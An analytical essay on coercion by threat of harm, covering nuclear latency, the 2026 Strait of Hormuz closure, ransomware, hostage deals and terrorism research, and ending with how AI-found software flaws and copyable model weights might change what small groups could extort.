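A latent nuclear state, which could build a bomb but has not, can credibly threaten to go on building if others refuse its demands. Building a bomb attacks nobody, and a government with dangerous enemies may want one anyway. Building one may bring sanctions or a preventive strike, but not the same consequences as destroying a city. The state's offer to stop is also more believable than a promise never to use a finished weapon, because inspectors can check whether a reactor is running or whether someone has broken the seals on a plant.

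But more capability does not always bring a better deal. According to New Books Network's summary of Volpe's book *Leveraging Latency*, a state needs enough capability to threaten to build a bomb, but not so much that others doubt its promise to refrain. Volpe's earlier *Atomic Leverage* (2017) called this middle range a "sweet spot". *Leveraging Latency* places its boundaries around the ability to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb.

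An example with invented figures shows why the price rises and then falls. Suppose a rival's bomb would be as bad for a country as losing 100 units of wealth.

| How far the programme has got | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance of a bomb despite a deal | Most that the deal is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 5% | 1% | 4 units |
| Able to produce fissile material | 50% | 10% | 40 units |
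| All the parts ready | 95% | 75% | 20 units |

Paying a state to give up its nuclear programme helps only as much as it lowers the chance that the state will get a bomb. An early programme is unlikely to produce a bomb, so a payment can't lower that chance much. A nearly finished programme is frightening, but the state could take the money and secretly assemble a weapon within weeks.

In the 1990s North Korea traded limits on its nuclear program for energy aid. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The next spring it unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and stopped building two larger ones. In return the United States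 promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs. The power reactors were to cost more than $4 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan would pay.

Yongbyon produced no more plutonium for eight years, and the oil arrived, though often late. The power reactors fell years behind schedule and were never finished. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium. When the United States confronted it in 2002 and stopped the oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the old reactor and extracted plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. It tested a bomb in 2006.

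Each government accused the other of breaking the deal first. North Korea had kept its spent fuel in the country under inspection, which protected it if the United States defaulted but also let it resume its programme quickly. By 2019 it had a nuclear arsenal. At a summit in Hanoi that year, it offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted most UN sanctions, and Trump refused. Closing one site would have left North Korea with its weapons and other facilities, so the offer was worth much less than it had been in 1994.

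Ukraine gave up far more. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles, but Ukraine had physical custody and might eventually have gained full control. Ukraine had sent the smaller tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992, with little in return, and it bargained harder over the strategic ones.

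In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the remaining warheads. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would provide at least $175 million to help dismantle the weapons. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action by the UN Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to defend it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

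Ukraine received the fuel and the dismantling money, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders in 2014 and again in 2022, and could veto any action by the Security Council. By then Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. Even so, Ukraine may not have been wrong to accept the deal. Controlling and maintaining the warheads would have taken years of work, probably without Western aid and with Russia trying to stop it. The case suggests that a state permanently trading away its weapons should prefer immediate payment to promises about the distant future.

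Iran has been both below and above the sweet spot's upper limit. It won sanctions relief in 2015 by accepting restrictions on a programme that could already produce fissile material. After the United States left that agreement, Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) recounts that a former head of Iran's nuclear agency compared its capabilities in 2024 to car parts that had all been made but not assembled. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the programme. Volpe's theory would predict such an attack on a state that exceeds the limit, but Iran had been in conflict with both countries for decades, and four case studies cannot establish exactly where the safe range ends.

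### Pressing a patron

A state can also direct its nuclear signals at a friend. Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic strategy in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). The weaker state reveals that it has nuclear weapons, or shows that it might use them, so that a powerful patron will step in to prevent their use. The patron fears a nuclear war in a region it cares about, even if it does not fear an attack on itself, and sending arms or a diplomat is a modest step to avoid one. The danger is also fairly believable, because a state usually sends such signals when it thinks it is losing a war.

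Narang's leading example is Israel in October 1973. The Egyptian and Syrian attacks went so well at first that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the country's survival. Israel reportedly prepared its nuclear-capable Jericho missiles in a way that American intelligence could detect, and the United States began a large airlift of arms on 14 October. But the Soviet Union was already flying arms to Egypt and Syria, which gave Nixon a strong reason to help Israel regardless of the missiles. A 2013 study for the American research organisation CNA, *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973*, concluded that the United States probably noticed some activity around the missiles, but found little evidence that Israel had used it as blackmail.

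The evidence about Pakistan in 1990 is just as disputed. During a crisis over Kashmir that spring, there were reports that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons, though several officials who served at the time later denied that it had made any such preparations. In May President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to Islamabad and New Delhi, and the crisis eased. If Pakistan wanted to draw in the United States, it got only mediation. By several accounts, Gates told Pakistan's president that his country would lose a war with India and should not expect American help. In October the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan because Bush would no longer certify that it had no bomb.

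The strategy therefore depends on how much the patron values the client. Israel mattered a great deal to Washington in 1973, but Pakistan mattered much less in 1990 because Soviet troops had left neighbouring Afghanistan the year before. A patron that dislikes being pressed can also restrain its client instead of helping it.

Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *General Nuclear Compellence* (2019) that a state can win concessions from allies and adversaries by acquiring nuclear weapons, without threatening anyone. This is the counterpart of general deterrence. If they are right, counting threats would miss many of the gains that nuclear weapons bring.

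Downes and Glaser reject the closely related assumption that every crisis involving a nuclear-armed state contains an implied nuclear threat. This assumption goes back at least to the American official Paul Nitze, who argued in 1956 that the mere possibility of nuclear use would affect all future wars. Downes and Glaser reply that nuclear weapons did not affect what happened in the vast majority of the crises that researchers have counted on this basis.

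The same objection applies to gains outside crises. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, took over Taiwan's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and received Nixon in 1972. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and ten years later the United States helped it win an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade. Both gained recognition after acquiring the bomb, but Washington wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, and later India's help against China, and would have wanted it even if neither had the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's count of territorial disputes, which included disputes whether or not anyone made a threat, also does not support the claim that nuclear weapons bring such gains. General compellence may still bring prestige, aid or attention, which are harder to count than land.

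### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran has no nuclear weapon, but in 2026 it found that it could hurt most of the world's economies by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is only 21 miles wide at its narrowest point, and about a fifth of the world's traded oil and natural gas used to pass through it. Iran began attacking ships after the American and Israeli strikes of 28 February, and declared the strait closed on 4 March. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel within days and peaked at $126. Responsible Statecraft quotes an Iranian lawmaker, Alireza Salimi, as saying that the strait "is more valuable to us than a nuclear bomb".

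An analysis from the Hoover Institution argues that Iran's real target in the Strait of Hormuz was commercial confidence. Insurance premiums surged before Iran had hit a single tanker, and shipping firms then stopped sailing because the risk of the passage exceeded the cost of avoiding it. Iran also let some ships through, including seven Malaysian ones in early April. Blavatnik School of Government's *Lessons from the Strait of Hormuz crisis* explains that closing the strait completely would have been self-defeating because Iran's own trade used it, so partial disruption was the rational choice. Partial disruption also allowed Iran to keep up the pressure for months.

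Iran's biggest success on paper was the memorandum of 17 June. Under the full text, published in Axios' *READ* (2026), the United States would begin lifting its naval blockade at once, allow Iran to export oil, and release frozen Iranian funds. A final deal would add a plan for at least $300 billion in reconstruction and an end to all sanctions. Iran promised its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through without charge for sixty days. It also reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks. According to Naharnet's *Iran will reopen Strait of Hormuz and can sell oil freely* (2026), the American concessions went further than those in the 2015 nuclear agreement.

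| Date in 2026 | What Iran obtained | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| April | A ceasefire and talks based on its own proposal | The talks failed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports |
| June | The memorandum | The truce broke down on 8 July, and the blockade resumed on 14 July |
| August | A draft plan to manage the strait with Oman | The blockade was still in force in late November |

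Part of the June gain was only the removal of a harm the closure had provoked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coercing Iran* describes how Washington responded to the failed reopening in April by intercepting ships that used Iranian ports. Iran then had to use some of its leverage to get this blockade lifted. The most valuable American promises also depended on a final deal the two sides never reached. The Straits Times' *US says Strait of Hormuz toll-free under Iran deal* (2026) quoted a senior American official as saying the reconstruction money would be "tied to performance".

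According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, the truce began to break down two weeks after the deal was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Talks nevertheless continued in Doha until further attacks on shipping ended the truce in July.

Iran then asked for more than an end to the war, insisting that the strait would not go back to being an open international waterway. It created the Persian Gulf Strait Authority to manage the strait. *Iran threatens 45 tankers with fines, confiscation in Hormuz escalation* (Verma and Tan, 2026) reported that in August the authority blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking its rules and threatened them with fines, detention and the loss of their cargoes. Under the plan with Oman, ships would enter by a route near Iran and leave by one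 near Oman, according to Naharnet's *Iran working to finalize Hormuz agreement with Oman* (2026).

For a time, the Trump administration appeared ready to concede joint management, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). The United States had not achieved its original aims of toppling Iran's government and ending its nuclear programme, and *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville, 2026) noted that Trump was under growing pressure to end an unpopular war before the congressional elections. But on 14 August, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that the United States said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely. The elections passed in November without a deal.

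Meanwhile, the rest of the world had begun to adapt. The data firm Kpler estimated that by mid-October oil was flowing through Hormuz at about 82 percent of the pre-war rate, and that total Middle East oil exports, by all routes, had passed their pre-war level. Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reported that more than 26 tankers a day crossed the strait in the first weeks of November, up from fewer than 25 on most days in October, even though Iran had stepped up its attacks.

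Iran still has leverage. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that crossings by ships with their transponders on have fallen to 6 percent of the pre-war number, though many crews now switch their transponders off to avoid attack. It also reports 33 strikes on commercial ships in November and cites an analyst who estimated in early December that oil flows had fallen to between 10 and 12 million barrels a day, from about 14 million in October. Freight and insurance remain very expensive.

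*Leverage at the Chokepoint*, from Rasanah, a Saudi institute that studies Iran, had predicted this difficulty. It argues that Iran's leverage is strongest at the height of a crisis and weakest when Iran tries to turn it into lasting political gains, because everyone, including Iran, then wants oil to flow again. The closure was also harder to end than to start. In April Iran said that it could not reopen the strait because it did not know where all its mines were. Many suspected that this was an excuse, but whether or not it was true, it made Iran's promise to reopen the strait less valuable. In late November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines*, Iran was offering to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States met its conditions, including an end to the blockade and to the war on all fronts.

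The closure won Iran a ceasefire, offers it had not received in years of nuclear talks, and less than four weeks without a blockade. It did not win a lasting settlement, but it obtained more from the United States than any nuclear threat has.

### Hostages and ransomware

Hostage-taking and ransomware follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, and they happen often enough for researchers to estimate how frequently they pay.

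Iran has also gained from holding Americans prisoner. In January 1981 it freed 52 hostages after 444 days, and the United States released about $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets, although most of that went to repay loans and settle claims. In September 2023 Iran freed five Americans in exchange for five Iranians and access to $6 billion that South Korean banks had been holding. The money moved to Qatar for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar agreed to deny Iran access to the money. Iran had already released the prisoners, so it had no way to enforce the deal.

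*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study by the think tank New America, examined the cases of Western citizens held by jihadist groups. Of the hostages from European Union countries, several of which are known to pay ransoms, 81 percent went free, compared with 25 percent of Americans, whose government refuses to pay such groups. Some of the gap may be due to differences in which groups held the hostages, since Islamic State wanted to kill Americans for publicity. Still, kidnappers seem to usually release hostages once they are paid. They have good reason to, because nobody would pay a group known for killing its hostages after collecting the ransom.

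Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. Many also steal data and demand money for not publishing it. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs, reported that 85 percent of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, but only 23 percent did in the third quarter of 2025. Among victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, 19 percent paid. Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Better backups account for part of the decline, since a victim who can restore the files does not need the key.

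Ransomware's success rate of 23 percent is close to the 20 percent that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for nuclear-armed challengers. Ransomware is still profitable because each attack costs the gang very little and it can attack again the next day. A state whose nuclear threat fails cannot simply try another hundred targets.

A ransomware victim can check whether a decryption key works but not whether the gang has deleted its copy of the stolen data. In March 2024 the American company Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, apparently paid $22 million to a gang called ALPHV. The gang's leaders kept the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. Another group then demanded a second ransom for the same data. When British police and their partners seized the servers of the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had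 paid to have it deleted.

Causing too much harm is also dangerous for the gang. In May 2021 an attack by the DarkSide gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut a system that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but petrol shortages had made the attack a matter of national security. The gang said its goal was to make money, "not creating problems for society". Within weeks the FBI had recovered most of the bitcoin, and DarkSide had lost its servers and closed.

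### Why modest harm is believed

A target should give up no more than the harm it expects to avoid. A small threat can therefore gain more than an enormous one if the target thinks the small one is much more likely to be carried out.

| | Threat of catastrophe | Threat of limited harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the threatener acts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of harm if the target refuses | 0.1% | 90% |
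| Chance of harm if the target pays | 0 | 10% |
| Most the target should pay | 1 | 8 |

The limited threat works better than the threat of catastrophe, even though its maker sometimes cheats. The catastrophe would be a hundred times worse, but the target hardly believes it will happen.

Targets believe threats of limited harm largely because the harm has already begun. In November, a shipping company could expect Iran to attack tankers because Iran had been attacking them since March. Each further attack added to the evidence and did Iran little harm compared with a nuclear war. Nobody can demonstrate a threat to destroy a city this way without carrying out much of it.

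Limiting the harm also leaves the coercer with something to offer in return for compliance. A kidnapper who kills his only hostage has nothing left to offer, and a state that destroys its neighbour's cities can no longer offer to spare them. A hacker who unlocks one file, or a government that lets a few tankers through, can show that compliance brings relief while still holding back the rest. The two sides can then exchange small steps, so neither has to trust the other with everything at once.

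The demand has to be modest too. A company can treat a ransom of $4 million as a business expense, and a government can usually explain a prisoner exchange to its voters, but few governments could explain surrendering a province. Someone who wants a great deal must usually inflict a great deal of harm, and the victim may then prefer to fight. Iran could have reopened the strait in exchange for an end to the blockade, but it also wanted lasting control over one of the world's main trade routes.

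### What these methods have in common

None of these methods requires the other side to believe that someone will deliberately start a catastrophe for gain. Russia already held Crimea by the time others had to respond. North Korea only had to keep its reactor running, Israel feared defeat, and Iran was already firing at ships.

The side that gains also leaves its opponent with an outcome it can accept. Ukraine survived as a state after losing Crimea, and the United States could afford fuel oil for North Korea. When the demand or the harm was much larger, the opponent usually fought back, as Ukraine did in 2022 and the FBI did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. India refused to accept even a small seizure at Kargil because it could win the posts back.

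How long a gain lasts depends mainly on whether the state that won it can still defend it after the bargain or seizure. Russia has kept Crimea with troops and missiles on the peninsula. North Korea kept its spent fuel and could return to making plutonium when the oil stopped. Ukraine and Iran gave up their leverage. Ukraine shipped its warheads away, and Iran released its prisoners before it could spend the $6 billion.

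## What small groups can gain from catastrophic capability

Russia had an army to hold Crimea, and North Korea had a reactor it could restart. Armed groups without a state usually have nothing comparable. As far as anyone knows, none has ever had a nuclear weapon, so the closest evidence of what they can win by doing harm comes from terrorism, meaning political violence against civilians by non-state groups. Because attacking civilians does not capture territory, terrorism relies on what Schelling called the power to hurt.

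### What attacks on civilians have won

Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined whether 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations achieved their stated goals. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or 7 percent. His scoring was generous, because he counted partial achievement as success and credited terrorism even when something else, such as a peace process, might have helped.

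Two of the three successes belong to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, which drove foreign peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli troops out in 2000. The third belongs to the Tamil Tigers, who controlled parts of northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990. Sri Lanka's army destroyed them in 2009 and took the land back.

The groups achieved three of eight goals that concerned territory, but none of the 22 that involved transforming a country's political system or destroying the country. Abrahms thought their choice of targets mattered more than their goals. All three successes went to groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats, while groups that mostly attacked civilians failed even when they wanted only territory.

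Abrahms draws his explanation from social psychology. People tend to infer a person's goal from the effects of that person's actions. A boy who sees his mother close a door, and notices that the room is now quieter, concludes that she wanted quiet. In the same way, citizens of a country hit by deadly bombings conclude that the bombers want to destroy it, whatever the bombers demand. Abrahms finds this reaction in Russia after the apartment bombings of 1999, in the United States after 11 September 2001, and in Israel during the first Palestinian uprising. A government that reaches the same conclusion has little reason to expect a concession to end the attacks. If Abrahms is right, violence against civilians makes a group's threat more believable and its assurance less believable, and mass killing should strengthen both effects.

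Other scholars have judged terrorism more effective. The political scientist Robert Pape linked six of eleven suicide bombing campaigns to significant changes in the target's policy. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven campaigns took place in three countries, and that Pape counted small gains as victories. For example, Pape credited Palestinian groups with Israel's limited withdrawals of 1994, although the number of Israeli settlers rose steeply in the same period.

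Abrahms's own sample has a weakness too. It includes only groups that were still active in 2001, so it omits movements that had already won and stopped fighting. One such movement, Algeria's National Liberation Front, bombed cafés as well as fighting the French army, and won independence in 1962. Groups may also attack civilians because they are too weak to fight soldiers, and that weakness could explain both why they chose those targets and why they failed. But *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that success was also rare in larger analyses covering hundreds of groups, with only 7 to 13 percent achieving some or all of their aims. About 40 percent ended because the police broke them up, and 43 percent ended by joining the political process.

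Some groups join the political process, which suggests that violence may get a group heard even when it does not settle the dispute in its favor. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) uses monthly data on 106 African rebel groups between 1989 and 2010 to test this. Thomas estimates that the chance of formal talks with the government was about 30 percent after a month without a successful terrorist attack, 50 percent after a month with six, and 88 percent after a month with about twenty. The 50 percent figure matches the chance for rebels who were stronger than the government. Groups averaged only 0.36 attacks a month, however, so the 88 percent figure rests on very few cases.

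Thomas also found that months with ten attacks were followed the next month by almost twice as many substantial concessions as months with no attacks. For political concessions alone, which exclude such things as food, medicine and security arrangements, her model implies about 1.6 times as many. Still, governments made a substantial concession in only 142 of more than 2,000 months of fighting, so even at double that rate most months would pass without one.

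Her figures may overstate what attacks on civilians achieve. Government officials and property were among the most common targets in her data. A group that can attack often may also be better organised in ways her broad measure of rebel strength misses. All of these groups were fighting civil wars and used guerrillas or regular forces as well as terrorism.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compared how civil wars ended for rebels who used terrorism and rebels who did not. She defined terrorism as deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Rebels who used it were less likely to win outright or to get a negotiated settlement, but their wars lasted longer. Terrorism may therefore help a group survive without helping its cause. Longer wars are only indirect evidence that it helps groups survive, because groups in hard wars may turn to terrorism.

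Thomas and Fortna could both be right. A rebel group might receive more invitations and offers while bombing and still end up with less than a group that never bombed anyone. An invitation to talks is valuable mainly because concessions seldom come without talks. It also brings recognition, which some groups want for its own sake. In 1974, two years after Palestinian gunmen killed eleven Israeli Olympic team members in Munich, the UN General Assembly invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to speak. Abrahms accepts that terrorism often wins attention of this kind, but he does not count it as achieving a policy goal.

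A group's violence may also benefit its supporters while leaving the group itself worse off. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, argue that a government may give the supporters some of what they want so that they stop funding and sheltering the group, which then becomes easier to defeat.

Thomas's explanation also depends on civilian support. She argues that attacks show civilians that the state cannot protect them, and provoke reprisals that drive them towards the rebels. In Nigeria, for instance, the army killed about 200 civilians in Baga in 2013 while pursuing the Islamist group Boko Haram, whose recruitment was growing. These effects can help only a group that civilians might join or turn to for protection. A few dozen people with a highly destructive weapon but no following would have to rely on fear alone.

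### Whether to hold a bomb or explode it

In *Thinking about Nuclear Terrorism* (1982), Schelling expected an organisation other than a national government to acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, the 1990s. He argued that it would gain more by holding them than by exploding them.

Schelling's argument starts with who could get a bomb. In a 1984 essay excerpted in *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, he wrote that much of the terrorism of the time came from people with "more passion than perseverance". Building a nuclear weapon would take money, brains, teamwork and discipline, and a group with all of these would also have time to think about what the weapon was for. In a later post, quoted in *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* (2011), he imagined the builders working in isolation for months and talking about little but the weapon in the evenings. He thought they would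 decide that blowing up Los Angeles or Vladivostok would "waste" it. They would see themselves as a nuclear power and want the influence that came with it.

Terrorists would still have to convince others that they had a bomb, and Schelling believed they could do so without setting it off. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Terrorists with nuclear weapons* (2005), he suggested that they might threaten military targets and keep the bomb intact if the threat worked. Even they, he wrote, might find mass destruction less satisfying than "keeping a major nation at bay".

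Schelling's argument supports using a bomb to keep a nation at bay, which is deterrence, better than it supports using one to make demands. A group that exploded its only bomb would lose all its bargaining power, and every major government would then be hunting its members. Unlike the United States after Hiroshima, it could not threaten to bomb more cities. If a government refused its demand, the group would usually do better to keep the bomb, and the government could work that out. The group would have less reason to hold back if soldiers were about to storm its building, because it would be about to lose the bomb anyway.

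In one respect a group's threat is easier to believe than a state's, because a group has no cities, trade or alliances to lose.

Schelling also assumes a disciplined group with political aims. The review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* summarises research by Charles Ferguson and colleagues, who thought almost any kind of terrorist group might want a bomb to blackmail or deter its opponents. But an apocalyptic sect might want to start a nuclear war that would end the world, and a religious movement with political aims might want to do as much harm as possible. A group that stole a finished bomb would skip the long preparation that Schelling thought would make its members think strategically.

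In *Between acquisition and use*, McIntosh and Storey (2018) challenged what they called the acquisition-use presumption, the belief that any terrorist organisation with a nuclear weapon would try to detonate it. They argued that such a group would have more attractive options, that its internal politics would work against detonation, and that an attack would increase the threats it faced.

In a 2019 article they described four of these options, which Global Security Review summarises as blackmail, opacity, latency and dormancy. Blackmail is an open threat. Dormancy, at the other extreme, means keeping the weapon entirely secret until the group uses it, so the weapon cannot deter anyone beforehand. A reply, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), found all three of their arguments unpersuasive and held that the presumption remains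 a valid basis for theory.

No case has settled the dispute. In a 2011 post quoted in Farley's *Nuclear Terrorism*, Schelling acknowledged that his forecast had been wrong, since no terrorist organisation was known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried and failed in the 1990s to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian technology. Al-Qaeda's alleged attempts to buy weapons and material also failed.

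Chechen rebels did something similar to what Schelling had described, with a far weaker device. In November 1995 they told a Russian television crew where to find a package of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park. The package could not have caused a nuclear explosion, and the rebels did not try to spread its contents. It proved that they had the material and brought them publicity, but no known concession. Russia agreed to withdraw from Chechnya the following August, after the rebels had retaken the regional capital by force.

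### What AI currently adds

AI might supply the skills that a small group lacks, letting it cause mass harm without scarce material or a large team. Researchers worry most about biological weapons, chemical weapons, and attacks on the software that societies depend on.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best experiment on biology, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial also did not test what trained biologists could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

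AI developers use thresholds of dangerous capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. These judgements are precautions, and do not show that any user has built a weapon or that no user could.

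The evidence is much stronger for software. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, that Claude had found while working with one researcher. Experts had been examining HAWK for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took Claude 60 hours. Causing a catastrophe would take far more than finding a flaw, since an attacker would probably have to disrupt many systems at once and keep them from recovering.

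### Proving the capability without losing it

A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, and knowing that the weapon works doesn't help its enemies protect their cities. But anyone who learns exactly what a software flaw is can start to fix it. HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the day after Anthropic published an attack on it. Nobody doubted the demonstration, but the withdrawal left nothing to attack. Withdrawing the proposal was easy because nobody was using HAWK yet.

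A group could announce that it had found a flaw without saying where, but a government that receives many such messages has little reason to believe any one of them, since anyone can make that claim. If the government does believe it, it can begin to protect itself without knowing the details. In December 2026, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use led American officials to urge a faster move to newer methods, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

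Ransomware gangs avoid this difficulty by attacking first and bargaining afterwards. But a small attack shows only that a group can do a small amount of harm, and it gives investigators evidence to follow. Proof of what biological weapon a group has would also help the authorities prepare, but the group would lose its leverage more slowly because developing and distributing a medical countermeasure takes far longer than fixing a program.

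### Capability that expires

Even a secret software flaw may not stay useful for long. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word of the flaws leaked early, and how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that no mass attacks were known.

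The defenders had an advantage here because well-intentioned researchers found the flaws first. A flaw known only to an attacker may survive much longer, and some organisations take months or years to install an available fix. But AI also helps defenders search for the flaws that attackers are keeping secret.

A threat of catastrophe is especially vulnerable to defenders fixing flaws, because it may depend on several flaws at once. Suppose defenders have a 20 percent chance each month of finding and fixing any given flaw, and an attack fails if even one of the flaws it needs is fixed.

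| Flaws the attack needs | Chance it still works after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 51% | 26% |
| Three | 51% | 13% | 2% |

A government facing such a threat can gain by dragging out the talks, which gives the group a reason to set a short deadline and act before its capability disappears. This urgency makes the threat more believable, but it also leaves the government less time to comply and makes any misunderstanding more dangerous. A nuclear-armed state is under much less pressure because its warheads last for decades with maintenance.

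The group could escape the problem if its AI found new flaws as fast as others fixed the old ones. Its leverage would then come from its ability to keep finding flaws, and it could reveal one flaw without giving up the rest. Whether it could do this depends on how good its AI is compared with the defenders'.

### Giving up something that can be copied

Ukraine gave up its warheads by shipping them to Russia, where others could count them. A group cannot prove in this way that it has given up an AI model, because the model consists of files, called weights, and the group could hand over its computers but keep a copy on a drive. The same problem applies to stolen data, software for breaking into systems and written instructions.

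Surrendering some models would achieve nothing, because anyone can download them. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot publicly released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent. Even a developer that tries to remove a capability may remove only part of it.

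A group could get less in return for disarming if its weapon can be copied. Suppose that refusing its demand leaves a 1 percent chance of an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, and that meeting the demand would do 5 units of harm. If the group would hand over its only bomb in return, the chance of an attack would fall to zero. Expected harm from an attack would fall by 10 units, so the government should agree. If the group can only hand over files that it has probably copied, the chance might fall only to 0.6 percent. Expected harm from an attack would then fall by 4 units, so the government should refuse.

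The group can still use its files to deter, because "Leave us alone and nothing will happen" does not depend on anyone checking that the files are gone. But a government that can never confirm they are gone may decide that leaving the group alone is too dangerous, and that arresting everyone who knows how to use the files is safer.

### Surviving the first blow

Nuclear-armed states protect their ability to retaliate with submarines, mobile missiles and shelters. A small group has to rely on hiding. Copying files helps, because a raid on one building won't destroy a copy kept in another country. It is easier to catch the people who can use the files and to seize their money, computers and laboratories. A group that relies on a company's AI model can also lose access suddenly. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that Russian and Iranian influence campaigns were using.

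The group also has to decide who may order an attack. Nautilus Institute's *THE NON-STATE DIMENSION OF NUCLEAR COMMAND, CONTROL AND COMMUNICATIONS* applies the always/never dilemma, which nuclear-armed states have long faced, to armed groups. Their weapons should always be available when the leaders want them and never go off when they don't. If one leader keeps sole control, the police can end the danger by catching that person. If many members can act on their own, an arrest may set off the attack it was meant to prevent. This would make the group harder to suppress, but its leader's promise of restraint would be less credible because any member could break it.

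The case of Aum Shinrikyo shows that a secret weapon may do little to protect its owner. The sect had money, trained scientists and a supply of the nerve agent sarin. In March 1995, with the police preparing to raid its premises, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, apparently to disrupt the investigation. The attack turned the whole country against the sect and failed to stop the raids, which began two days later. The police arrested the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. Aum had not openly threatened to retaliate if the police came, so the case does not test whether such a threat would have stopped them.

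### When the defender has stronger AI

A small nuclear arsenal can deter a country with a large one because a single warhead destroys a city no matter how many the other side has. A software attack, by contrast, may fail against defenders with better AI, who could find the flaw first, notice the intrusion or repair the damage quickly.

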